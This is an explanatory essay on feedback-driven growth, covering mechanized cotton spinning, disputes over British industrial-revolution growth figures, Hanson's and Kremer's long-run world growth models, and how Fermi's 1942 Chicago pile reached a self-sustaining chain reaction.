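Cotton manufacture had its own feedback loop. The flying shuttle, patented in 1733, let weavers work faster, but spinners still made one thread at a time. *Edward Baines on the Mechanization of Spinning*, an extract from a history published in 1835, describes weavers whose own families could not spin enough yarn to keep them busy. Inventors responded with three spinning machines: James Hargreaves's jenny in the mid-1760s, Richard Arkwright's water-frame a few years later, and Samuel Crompton's mule in about 1779. Yarn became plentiful, and weaving became the slow stage. Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom in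 1785, but most weaving moved to factories only after decades of improvement.

The best-known measure of the change is Harold Catling's estimate of the labor needed to spin 100 pounds of very fine cotton yarn, which falls from 50,000 hours by hand to about 2,000 with Crompton's first mule and about 135 with the mules of 1825. Nobody in Britain spun yarn this fine before the mule, so Catling had to take his figure for hand spinning from India. *After the great inventions* (Maw, Solar and colleagues, 2022) gives new estimates for the kinds of yarn that British spinners produced.

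The table converts their estimates into hours, assuming a 12-hour day. It counts 100 pounds of yarn as 1,600 hanks of 840 yards each, which is correct for the coarse yarn spun by hand. Water-frames and mules made finer yarn, so the table understates their advantage.

| Hours per 100 pounds | 1760s | 1770s | 1790s | Early 1830s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning wheel | 2,400 | | | |
| Jenny | | 750 | 260 | |
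| Water-frame, later the throstle | | 375 | 210 | 25 |
| Mule | | 480 | 140 | 23 |

The first machines had up to 48 spindles, but each spindle produced much less than a spinning wheel. A wheel produced eight hanks a day, while each spindle on an early jenny produced only 1.6, because the machine could not match human fingers and the thread kept breaking. A jenny with 16 spindles therefore did the work of about three wheels.

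Most of the gain came later, through many small improvements. Maw and colleagues collected 1,465 newspaper advertisements for spinning machinery and found that the average mule grew from about 100 spindles in the late 1780s to over 300 by the end of the 1820s. From the 1790s to the early 1830s, output per mule worker rose almost sixfold. Spindles per mule rose by 76 percent, mules per worker by 39 percent, and yarn per spindle by 140 percent, mainly because the machines ran faster.

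Productivity in spinning rose suddenly by almost any standard. Output per worker had changed little since the spinning wheel spread through Europe in the Middle Ages, then rose about a hundredfold in some 65 years, doubling roughly every ten. Baines wrote that a spinner now made as much yarn in a day as he once made in a year, and Maw and colleagues found this roughly right. A hand spinner made about 2,000 hanks a year, while a man with two spinning mules and a few child assistants made 1,788 a day.

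The rise is smaller if you count the workers who cleaned and prepared the cotton. On that measure, yarn per worker rose from about 94 pounds a year with the spinning wheel to 894 in 1817 and 2,919 in 1850, a 31-fold increase over roughly 90 years.

### How fast did the whole economy grow?

Until the 1980s, most economists thought the national economy had also accelerated sharply. In 1962 Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole estimated that output per person grew by about 1.1 percent a year from 1780 to 1801 and by 1.6 percent from 1801 to 1831, after hardly growing in the previous twenty years. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley then revised the figures downwards. Crafts's 1985 estimates for the same two periods were only about 0.35 and 0.5 percent a year.

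Estimates of productivity (output relative to the labor and capital used) changed in the same way. In a 1981 estimate, productivity growth jumped from 0.2 percent a year before 1800 to 1.3 percent between 1800 and 1830. Crafts instead estimates 0.3 percent a year from 1780 to 1831 and 0.75 percent from 1831 to 1873. His last update, *The sources of British economic growth since the industrial revolution* (Crafts, 2023), also found that productivity growth was very slow to accelerate.

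The main reason for the revision was that earlier indexes gave cotton too much weight in the years when the industry was still small. Cotton made up less than 3 percent of British industrial output in 1770, though more than a fifth by 1831. The economist Joseph Schumpeter had cotton in mind when he wrote in 1939 that English industrial history "can almost be resolved into the history of a single industry", a remark quoted at the start of O'Brien's *The Precocious Mechanization of a Global Industry* (2019).

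Suppose, for example, that new industries produce 2 percent of a country's output and grow by 8 percent a year, while everything else grows by 1 percent. The whole economy grows by 1.14 percent. A statistician who mistakenly gives the new industries a weight of 20 percent will report 2.4 percent and conclude that a revolution is under way. At these growth rates, the new industries make up 7 percent of output after twenty years and 23 percent after forty, and the economy's growth rate rises to 1.5 and then 2.6 percent. A sudden change in a small industry can therefore produce a gradual acceleration in the total.

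More recently, Stephen Broadberry and colleagues extended the record back to 1270 with estimates of output per person. Bouscasse and colleagues describe these estimates as showing slow but steady growth from the start. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) uses a series based partly on the same estimates and describes growth before 1700 as almost indiscernible. Both descriptions are fair, since people living through growth of 0.2 percent a year would not notice it, but it would more than double incomes in four centuries.

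### When growth began

Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) date the start of productivity growth in England to about 1600. They use wages and population, which are among the best-recorded figures for the period. Between 1300 and 1450, plague halved the population, and real wages rose because each remaining worker had more land. By 1630, population and wages had both returned almost exactly to their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown in the meantime, wages should have been higher than in 1300 at the same population.

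In its simplest form, the calculation is:

log wage = constant + log productivity − 0.7 × log population

Bouscasse and colleagues estimated the 0.7 from the rise in wages after the Black Death of 1348. A value of 0.7 means that doubling the population lowers wages by about 38 percent if productivity stays the same. A smaller fall implies that productivity has risen.

This simple version gives no growth before 1600, 4 percent a decade from then until 1810, and 19 percent a decade afterwards, which looks like a sharp break. The full version gives 0, 2 and 5 percent, because it attributes some of the growth to buildings and machinery, and much more to the declining importance of land. Firewood, draft animals and human muscle all need land, while coal needs very little. The full version doesn't count this shift away from land as productivity growth. Holding the importance of land constant raises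 the last figure from 5 to 16 percent. Much of the disagreement about a break in 1810 is therefore about whether to count the switch to coal as productivity growth.

The start date of 1600 is uncertain. The simple version of the model gives a 60 percent probability that growth began before 1640 and 73 percent that it began before 1680. The model also cannot date the later acceleration, because it fixes that date at 1810 in advance. The ranges around the 2 and 5 percent estimates, 1 to 4 percent and 3 to 8 percent, overlap slightly. An earlier series by Gregory Clark had shown productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. Bouscasse and colleagues traced part of the difference between his results and theirs to an error in his data.

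Occupations provide separate evidence of an early start. Patrick Wallis, Justin Colson and David Chilosi found that the share of workers in farming was stable during the sixteenth century and began a long fall in about 1600. Researchers at Cambridge have estimated that among working men the share fell from nearly two-thirds in 1600 to little more than two-fifths by 1740. Many of the others were weavers, smiths and shoemakers using hand tools, so England was an industrial country by occupation before it had many machines.

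### The case for a real break

Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson argued in 1992 that national averages hide the revolution. The population of Lancashire, the center of the cotton industry, grew from about 300,000 in 1750 to 1.3 million in 1831. Berg and Hudson also objected to dividing the economy into modern and traditional sectors, because each changed the other. For example, cheap machine-made yarn created work for many thousands of hand weavers.

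In 1997, Peter Temin used evidence from trade to argue that efficiency gains in Britain were not confined to cotton and a few other industries. If they had been, he reasoned, Britain should have imported most other manufactured goods, but it exported a wide range of them. Harley and Crafts replied that Britain would have exported such goods anyway because it was crowded and needed to buy food abroad. Their reply weakens Temin's argument but does not show that efficiency in the smaller industries stagnated.

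The relation between population and wages is stronger evidence of a break. England's population almost tripled between 1750 and 1850. By the simple formula above, that should have cut real wages by about half if productivity had not risen. Instead, wages stagnated for some decades and then rose. Earlier population growth had always ended in falling wages, so even if the economy grew as slowly as the revised estimates suggest, it had escaped an old limit.

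Industry arrived suddenly compared with the long history of farming, but much less suddenly compared with the British economy just before it. Hanson puts the farming economy's doubling time at 900 years, and the 250 years from 1600 to 1850 are little more than a quarter of that. Crafts estimates that the British economy grew by 0.6 percent a year between 1760 and 1780. At that rate it would double in 116 years, and the 70 years from 1780 to 1850 are about 60 percent of that.

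### Why Britain, and why then?

Joel Mokyr, who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, explains sustained growth by a loop between two kinds of knowledge. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions that work, such as a recipe or a drawing, and propositional knowledge explains why they work. Windmills, heavy plows and the printing press were important inventions, but incomes stopped rising after each one. Mokyr thinks this was because people did not know why their techniques worked, so they found them hard to improve and wasted effort on impossible projects such as perpetual motion machines. From the seventeenth century, scientists measured more carefully and repeated one another's experiments, and their results began to reach workshops. Research on air pressure and vacuums, for example, helped improve the steam engine.

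According to the Nobel Prize summary, Mokyr adds two conditions. Britain had many artisans and engineers who could turn a design into a working product, and its Parliament made it harder for threatened trades to block new methods.

The loop explains why growth continued better than it explains why growth began. Spinning machines required skilled carpentry and metalwork but little science. Cornish engineers used high-pressure steam for decades before the theory of heat explained why it saved so much coal, which happened after 1850. Later industries such as steelmaking and electricity fit Mokyr's account much more closely.

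Robert Allen offers a simpler, economic explanation. British wages were high and coal was cheap, so machines that saved labor and burned coal were worth inventing there and not elsewhere. This explains the Newcomen engine well, because the engine would have been useless without coal at the pithead, but it fits spinning less well, since most hand spinners were poorly paid women and children.

Other economists point to the Glorious Revolution of 1688, which gave Parliament control over the king and made property more secure. If growth began in about 1600, the revolution came too late to have started it. Nor did growth clearly accelerate afterwards in Bouscasse and colleagues' simple model, where it was 4.2 percent a decade before 1680 and 4.5 percent after. An early start fits better with the spread of printing and literacy, the sale of monastery lands, or the growth of overseas trade, which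 helped London expand from 55,000 people in 1520 to 475,000 in 1670. But so much changed in that century that we cannot tell from the date alone which changes mattered.

### Why steam and electricity paid off late

Steam made very little difference to productivity during the period usually called the industrial revolution. Crafts calculated how much steam, in both fixed engines and railways, added each year to the growth of output per worker.

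| Period | Growth in steam horsepower per worker (percent a year) | Steam's contribution to growth in output per worker (percentage points a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3 | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 3.9 | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 4.2 | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 5.2 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9 | 0.21 |

Steam's contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's engine, and railways accounted for two-thirds of the peak. Crafts attributes the delay to the time engineers needed to discover what steam could do. His figures also suggest a simpler reason, which is that steam power started from almost nothing. It grew at a fairly steady 4 to 5 percent a year per worker throughout, but even in 1830 engines made up only about 1.5 percent of Britain's capital. However good they were, they could not have had much effect on the national figures before then.

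The calculation omits indirect benefits, such as new ways of organizing work around an engine. These were probably small before 1850, because inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other forms of power. They may have been considerable later, when smoother engines and steamships allowed larger factories and more specialized trade. Including them would make the effect of steam look even later.

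The first commercial power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electricity did not have its main effect on American productivity until about 40 years later. The economic historian Paul David attributed much of the delay to the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Factories had several floors to keep the machines close to the engine. At first, many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts, so they saved little.

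The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then spread the machines over a single floor in the order of the work and run only those they needed. But this required a new building, which few owners would put up while the old one was still usable. Electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the power in American factories in 1900, and about half by 1920.

### What could an observer in 1780 have known?

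In 1780 Hargreaves's, Arkwright's and Crompton's spinning machines all existed, and Watt's engine had been on sale for four years. A visitor to Arkwright's mills could see that spinning was changing fast, but nobody knew how fast the country as a whole was growing, or even whether it was. England's population had risen by well over a million since 1688, but Britain held no census until 1801, and that year, 1780, the philosopher Richard Price published an essay arguing that the population had fallen.

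In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith explained growth by the division of labor, using a pin factory as his example. He mentioned steam engines mainly to tell a story about a boy who rigged up a string to work the valves for him. He expected a country to eventually acquire all the wealth its soil, climate and position allowed, after which wages and profits would be low. He also reported the common belief that Britain's population would take at least 500 years to double, but England's doubled within about 60.

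In 1798 Thomas Malthus argued that population would always tend to outgrow the food supply. He supposed, as an optimistic case, that Britain's food production might double in 25 years and then rise by the same amount every 25 years. At that rate, Britain could feed 35 million people after a century. Britain did have about that many people in 1898, but they ate a great deal of imported grain and were much better off than their ancestors. Malthus's theory fits the evidence from England before 1600 very well, but it was ceasing to apply when he published it.

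People closer to the machines expected more. In 1772 Arkwright predicted that each worker in his new mill would soon spin a thousand hanks a day. According to Maw and colleagues, the actual figure was about 50 in that decade, and even in the early 1830s it was about 760 on the machine that replaced his. Matthew Boulton, Watt's business partner, wrote in 1781 that people in the big cities were "steam mill mad". In a poem of 1791, the physician Erasmus Darwin predicted that steam would soon drive barges, fast carriages and perhaps flying machines. He was right about the boats and trains, although no major railway opened for another forty years.

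A careful observer in 1780 would still have had good reason to agree with Smith. Holland had recently been the richest country in Europe, but its growth had faded. Long periods of invention and prosperity in Song China and the medieval Islamic world had also ended. Spinning machines were a reason to expect cheaper cloth, but nothing in the historical record suggested that one improvement would keep leading to another for two centuries.

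## World economic growth since prehistory

Researchers have estimated world population back to about a million years ago and used it to estimate world output, the total value of what people produce in a year. These figures can be read as a few long periods of steady growth, each of which gave way fairly quickly to a much faster one. They can also be read as one continuous acceleration, with farming and industry only small deviations from the trend.

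### Where the figures come from

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, compiled the series below, in dollars at 1990 prices.

| Year | Population (millions) | Output per person ($) | World output ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | 4 | 400 | 1.6 |
| 1 CE | 168 | 467 | 78 |
| 1000 | 265 | 453 | 120 |
| 1700 | 603 | 658 | 397 |
| 1820 | 1,042 | 712 | 741 |
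| 1913 | 1,793 | 1,543 | 2,767 |
| 1960 | 3,042 | 2,764 | 8,407 |
| 2019 | 7,620 | 9,663 | 73,640 |

The $400 is an assumption about what people need to survive. Roodman assumed that income rose in line with population between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, so the output figures for that period contain almost no information beyond the population figures. The population figures come from a 1978 atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones. Open Philanthropy quotes them as writing, "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often."

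Other authors' totals rarely differ from theirs by more than 30 percent, but this agreement is weak evidence of accuracy because the authors copied from one another. A database that climate researchers use lists possible errors of 5 percent for 1900, 25 percent for 1700, 75 percent for the year 1 and 100 percent for 10,000 BCE.

### Hanson's growth periods

Hanson (1998, revised 2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a series of exponential curves to 54 estimates of world output, the earliest for two million years ago. His preferred fit has three periods, and he added the growth of animal brains for comparison.

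| What grew | Doubling time | Became dominant | Speed-up over the previous period | Doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | | 16 |
| Hunting economy | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times | 8.9 |
| Farming economy | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 250 times | 7.6 |
| Industrial economy | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 times | More than 9.2 |

The date of 2020 looks far too late for industry. In Hanson's model, however, a new kind of economy starts small inside the old one, and it becomes dominant only when it contributes more to world output than the old one does. The model combines an old economy *x* and a new economy *y* like this:

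output = (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*)

If *a* is 1, the two add up. If *a* is large, output follows whichever is larger, so the change is sharp. If *a* is close to zero, the two blend for a long time. Hanson estimated *a* at 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. He thought farming had replaced hunting abruptly because they competed for land and labor, whereas industry and farming had helped each other.

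These estimates also imply how long each change took. The overall growth rate is a weighted average of the old and new economies' rates, and the new economy's weight rises from 10 to 90 percent in ln 81 / (*a* × the difference between the two rates). That comes to about 2,400 years for farming and 430 years for industry. Relative to the earlier economy's doubling time, the change to farming was far more sudden than the change to industry, which took almost half the farming economy's doubling time.

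The first of these lengths is very uncertain. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson wrote that his model implied a smooth acceleration from about 100,000 to 5,000 years ago, a period about forty times as long. He called the data on the early periods "pretty poor". One of his early figures, half a million people in about 750,000 BCE, probably contains an error, since Roodman found that the land area and population density behind it multiply to 9.65 million.

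Hanson reported an average error of 1.7 percent for his preferred model and 10 percent for the best single hyperbola, which reached infinity in 2004. But his model has eight adjustable numbers, and a hyperbola needs only two or three. He also tried simply adding exponentials, but that version needed a fourth exponential with a doubling time of 58 years, which he found hard to interpret.

Hanson predicted the next period's doubling time by assuming that growth would speed up by one of the three ratios in the table. Dividing the industrial period's 6.3 years by 140, 150 or 250 gives a doubling time of one to two and a half weeks. In his 2008 article for IEEE Spectrum, he started from the actual doubling time of about 15 years and got a week to a month. When the next period would start is much less certain. If the industrial period had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would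 have ended in 1976 or 1996. Using the 16 doublings of brains gives 2072.

Three ratios are very few to extrapolate from, and one of them compares brain volume with economic output. Hanson did test his models by fitting them only to data before 1900. The simple sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and his preferred version predicted 22-fold. In his data, it grew 37-fold. This is a fair test of how well the models describe an existing period, but it provides little evidence about whether another will follow.

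### A single accelerating curve

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, explained growth by a cycle between population and technology. An invention takes the same effort to make however many people use it, and if everyone has the same chance of inventing something, twice as many people will have twice as many ideas. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to population. For most of history, better technology mainly allowed more people to live and hardly raised incomes, so population grew in step with technology. The growth rate of population should then be proportional to population itself.

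Kremer's data fit this quite well. His main estimate is that population grows by 0.524 percent a year for every billion people alive, leaving out a negligible constant.

A more general form of the equation, for any quantity *y*, is:

growth rate = *s* × *y*ᴮ

If *B* is zero, growth is exponential. If *B* is above zero, growth is hyperbolic, and *y* becomes infinite on a definite date. To find the date, let *u* = *y*⁻ᴮ, which shrinks towards zero as *y* grows. By the chain rule, *u* changes at a rate of −*B* × *y*⁻ᴮ × the growth rate. Putting in *s* × *y*ᴮ for the growth rate leaves −*sB*, a constant. So *u* falls in a straight line and reaches zero after:

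*T* = *y*₀⁻ᴮ / (*sB*) = 1 / (*B* × the growth rate at the start)

Kremer estimates that *B* is 1. The world had about 0.9 billion people in 1800, so the equation gives a growth rate of 0.524 × 0.9, or 0.47 percent a year. Population would then become infinite after 1/0.0047, or about 212 years, in 2012. The equation gives 1.70 billion people in 1900, compared with an actual population of about 1.63 billion. It gives 3.7 billion in 1960, compared with 3.0 billion, and 8.7 billion in 1990, compared with 5.3 billion.

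Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues published the best-known calculation of this kind in *Science* in 1960, concluding that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026. The population scientist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the day was a joke, since it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the paper gave a margin of five and a half years either way. When the date arrived, the world had a little over eight billion people. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, objected that a new assessment that year had overlooked the irony in the 1960 paper. He argued that von Foerster expected social or ecological limits to stop the growth well before 2026.

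Roodman applied the equation to world output and added random shocks at every moment, so that a plague or a lucky invention could affect all later output. He fitted this model to data from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and estimated *B* at 0.55, which means each doubling should take about 68 percent as long as the one before. In half of his simulated futures, output reached infinity by 2047.

Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries suggest. He did not think output would become infinite. In a related model, he let production use up natural resources, and the explosion turned into a collapse.

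### Garfinkel's criticism of the early data

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, questioned whether the evidence supports hyperbolic growth. He argued that the early figures are largely guesses and that the good fit depends on them. He thought Kremer's statistics showed only that population growth is faster now than it used to be, which was already known. Growth that sped up in a few bursts could have produced much the same result.

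We can check this by comparing Kremer's estimate with the recorded growth in each period. The table uses Kremer's population figures up to 1990 and Roodman's afterwards. The last column applies the 0.524 percent to the geometric mean of the populations at the start and end of the period.

| Period | Recorded population growth (percent a year) | Growth by Kremer's estimate (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
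| 10,000–5000 BCE | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| 5000–1000 BCE | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1000 BCE–1 CE | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| 1–1000 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| 1000–1700 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 1700–1900 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| 1900–1960 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 1960–1990 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| 1990–2019 | 1.3 | 3.3 |

Kremer's estimate fits recorded growth very well from 1700 to 1990. It implies that the growth rate should have risen about 25-fold between 5000 BCE and 1700, but the recorded rate went up and down with little overall trend. It averaged 0.07 percent a year, close to the 0.076 percent of Hanson's farming period. That agreement doesn't independently support Hanson's model, because he fitted it to much the same population figures.

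Kremer reported that growth was already rising before industrialization, from 0.037 percent a year between 10,000 BCE and the year 1 to 0.073 percent between then and 1600. But the first average combines five thousand years of almost no growth with five thousand years at 0.07 percent. If we divide the record at 5000 BCE instead, growth jumps once and then stays level until 1600.

The figures are too poor to establish the jump either. If there were 2 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, growth over the next five thousand years was four times as fast as the table shows. If there were 8 million, the population fell. Radiocarbon dates from North America suggest that foragers there were multiplying about ten times as fast as the world figures imply for that period.

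Kremer anticipated some of these doubts. He pointed out that random errors would tend to hide his pattern. If a historian's estimate of the population in some year is too low, growth after that year looks too fast, so the error links small populations with rapid growth, the opposite of what Kremer found. He also noted that early growth must have been tiny whatever the exact figures, since otherwise there would have been far more people by Roman times. It is therefore certain that growth sped up between the Stone Age and the present, but not whether it did so smoothly.

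Kremer's best evidence comes from comparing separate regions rather than from world totals. Rising seas at the end of the ice age cut the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island off from the Old World and from one another. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions should have progressed furthest by 1500, and they had. The Old World had about 4.9 people per square kilometer, the Americas 0.36 and Australia 0.03. Tasmania had fewer kinds of tools than Australia, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the chance of the four inhabited regions falling into the right order by luck at 1 in 24. But the regions also differed in climate and in which plants and animals people could domesticate, so this is only moderate support for the idea. A larger population could also speed up invention without producing a smooth curve.

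Roodman tested the effect of errors in the early data by scaling the figures up or down, by a factor of up to 2.7 for the oldest. The median end date moved only to 2043 or 2050. However, he shifted all the figures in the same direction, and errors that varied from one date to the next could change the result more. The result depended heavily on the starting point. When he began a million years ago instead of in 10,000 BCE, the fitted model gave a 98 percent chance that humanity's economy would never take off.

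In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that Garfinkel had mostly disputed a *B* of exactly 1, while any value above zero makes projected output go to infinity. But he accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, it gave about a 10 percent chance that output would be as high as it was in 1820. Garfinkel thought the most likely alternative was that growth in each earlier era had been irregular, with a rough upper limit on its speed. Christiano, who leaned towards the continuous view, agreed that the data were too poor to show whether growth had been accelerating much before the industrial revolution.

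### The slowdown since the 1960s

Recent data are far better, and they count against the hyperbola. The next table compares the growth predicted by Roodman's fitted equation, without its random shocks, with the growth in his own output series.

| Period | Growth rate by the equation at the start (percent a year) | Actual average (percent a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7 | 2.1 |
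| 1913–1950 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7 | 4.9 |
| 1970–1990 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1 | 3.5 |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

For a century and a half, growth was faster than the equation predicts, but since about 1990 it has been slower. By 2019 the predicted rate was about 7 percent a year. Random shocks would not have kept growth on one side of the prediction for so long.

Kremer's answer is that once people become rich enough, they have fewer children, so better technology no longer leads to more inventors. He included this in a fuller version of his model, which predicts that population growth will level off and then fall. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, similarly uses falling birth rates to reconcile the long acceleration with 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. This explanation is convincing, but it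 means that the old curve should continue only if something else, such as AI, takes over the role of a growing population. Roodman allowed that the steady growth might be a temporary departure from the curve, since economists have no simple theory of why it should last.

Hanson's preferred model also fits the slowdown poorly. In that model the industrial economy becomes dominant in 2020, so growth should still have been rising between 2000 and 2019, averaging about 5.4 percent a year. Actual growth averaged 3.7 percent, or 4.4 percent after adding the allowance of about 0.7 points a year that Hanson's data include for better and more varied goods. His simple sum of exponentials fits better, since its 15-year doubling time implies steady growth of 4.7 percent.

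### Where the two readings differ

In Hanson's account, the growth rate changes suddenly, at least compared with the long periods before each change. Kremer and Roodman apply the same equation to the whole of history, so their accounts have no sudden changes of rate. When Roodman plotted output with both axes logarithmic and time counted backwards from 2050, the farming and industrial revolutions appeared as gentle waves along a straight line.

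The hyperbola and Hanson's model are hard to tell apart during the industrial revolution, since Hanson's change of rate takes more than four centuries and growth rises smoothly throughout. They differ much more over the millennia before, when growth stays level in Hanson's model, and in what a steady period implies. If growth is hyperbolic, each decade without acceleration is evidence that the pattern has ended, whereas in Hanson's model a long steady period is normal and there is little warning of the next change. In one of his illustrations, growth in 2041 is 6 percent faster than usual, as if 4 percent had become 4.24, and by 2047 output has multiplied by more than it did in the previous two million years.

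Recent work on productivity questions Hanson's assumption that growth is exponential between the breaks. In *Is Growth Additive?*, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026) found that productivity rises by roughly equal amounts, not equal percentages. If a productivity index starts at 100 and gains 2 points a year, it grows by 2 percent at first but only 1 percent after fifty years. This corresponds to a *B* of −1 in the general equation above. Output can still grow exponentially if population and capital grow fast enough, so the finding does not directly contradict Hanson's fit.

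Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2023) described the more distant past as a series of straight lines, with the yearly gain stepping up in about 1650, 1830 and 1930. This gives three separate changes where Hanson has one long change from farming to industry.

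## The nuclear chain reaction

A nuclear chain reaction follows one simple rule in every round, and physicists can measure it, whereas the records of world output are too poor to show which feedback rule, if any, the economy followed. Each uranium nucleus that splits releases two or three neutrons, which may split further nuclei. People first produced a self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago on December 2, 1942. It is an unusually clear historical case of feedback producing an abrupt change within minutes.

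### The 57th layer

The physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built a "pile" of graphite bricks and uranium lumps in a squash court under the stands of the University of Chicago's stadium. Graphite slows neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium, but impurities absorb some neutrons and others escape through the pile's surface. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons this way, so the team kept adding layers. Cadmium strips absorbed neutrons to keep the reaction from starting early.

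The team finished the 57th layer on December 1. The U.S. Department of Energy's *The First Reactor* (1982), which draws on interviews with people who were there, describes the next day. Fermi had all but one of the control rods withdrawn, and the physicist George Weil pulled out the last one in stages. At 10:37 a.m. Weil moved it to the 13-foot mark. The neutron counters clicked faster, and a pen recording the intensity began to climb. Fermi pointed to where on the paper the pen would level off, and a few minutes later it leveled off there. The same thing happened after each of the next few pulls. Then an automatic safety rod slammed in because someone had set its trigger too low, and Fermi sent everyone to lunch.

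At 3:25 p.m. Weil pulled the rod out another foot. Fermi said that this time the trace would "climb and continue to climb", and it did. The reaction ran for 28 minutes and reached about half a watt, less than a small flashlight uses, before a safety rod stopped it.

### The multiplication factor

The multiplication factor, *k*, is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Before the last pull of the control rod, *k* was slightly below 1. With all the cadmium out, the finished pile had a *k* of about 1.0006.

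Uranium nuclei occasionally split by themselves, so a pile always has a small supply of new neutrons. Suppose this supply adds one neutron in every round. After many rounds, the number in the pile is:

1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ + …

If *k* is below 1, the terms shrink and the sum approaches 1/(1 − *k*). That is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when it is 0.99 and 1,667 when it is 0.9994. This is why the pen leveled off at a higher point each time. If *k* is 1 or more, the terms never shrink and the sum has no limit.

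The table compares two piles that start with no neutrons. It assumes that the number of neutrons in a pile with a *k* of 1.0006 doubles every two minutes, the figure Yudkowsky gave in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*.

| Minutes | Neutrons when *k* is 0.9994 | Neutrons when *k* is 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 833 | 1,667 |
| 4 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 1,615 | 51,667 |
| 20 | 1,665 | 1,705,000 |

The second pile has only twice as many neutrons as the first after two minutes, but about a thousand times as many after twenty, when the first has almost stopped changing. The number of neutrons never jumps in either pile. A difference of 0.0012 in *k* determines whether the growth levels off or continues until something else stops it.

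### How Fermi predicted the threshold

Each night during construction, the team left a piece of indium foil near the center of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and measured its activity the next morning. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, explains how the team used these readings to predict the threshold. The reading grows without limit as *k* approaches 1, so the square of the pile's effective radius divided by the reading falls to zero at the threshold. This ratio is much easier to extrapolate than the reading itself.

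The first three columns below come from Fermi's report. The last extends a straight line through that row and the one before.

| Layers built | Foil reading (counts per minute) | Radius squared ÷ reading | Threshold on a straight line (layer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 | |
| 25 | 148 | 270 | 48 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 | 50 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 | 53 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 | 54 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 | 56 |

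Extrapolating in a straight line gave a threshold that was too early, an error on the safe side. Fermi drew a curve through the points, and it reached zero at about the 56th layer. According to the Department of Energy's history, he could predict the threshold "almost to the exact brick" days in advance.

Earlier predictions were much less accurate. The team had tested small piles that could not sustain a reaction and used the results to calculate how a large one would behave. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account published in 1945, the pile reached its critical size at three-quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Fermi concluded that the small piles had led the team to underestimate *k* by 0.003 or 0.004, at least five times the margin by which the finished pile's *k* exceeded 1. The theory predicted a threshold, but Fermi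 needed readings from the growing pile to find the exact layer at which the pile would reach it.

### Delayed neutrons

At a *k* of 1.0006, the number of neutrons doubles after about 1,155 rounds (ln 2 / ln 1.0006). If that takes two minutes, the average round lasts about a tenth of a second. But in a graphite pile, a typical neutron lasts only about a thousandth of a second before something absorbs it. The average round is much longer because a few neutrons appear late.

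More than 99 percent of neutrons come out at the moment of fission. The rest come from the fragments of the split nucleus, some of which release a neutron seconds or even a minute later. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) works through an example in which 0.65 percent of neutrons are late, by 12.5 seconds on average, and the others complete a round in 0.00005 seconds:

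0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 = 0.0813 seconds

The one neutron in 154 that is delayed thus makes the average round about 1,600 times longer. Without delayed neutrons, a reaction with a *k* of 1.0006 would double every 0.06 seconds in this reactor and about every 1.2 seconds in a graphite pile. The graphite pile's output would double about 52 times in one minute, unless heat wrecked the pile first.

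Yudkowsky's doubling time of two minutes is probably a little too long. Fermi reported that the intensity doubled roughly every minute with all the cadmium out, and that the "relaxation time" was about two minutes. Physicists normally use this term for the time something takes to grow by a factor of about 2.72, which would make the doubling time 83 seconds. Yudkowsky's figure may have come from Smyth, who explained the term as the time to double. The correction makes little difference to the argument, since doubling times of one to two minutes imply an average round of 0.05 to 0.1 seconds.

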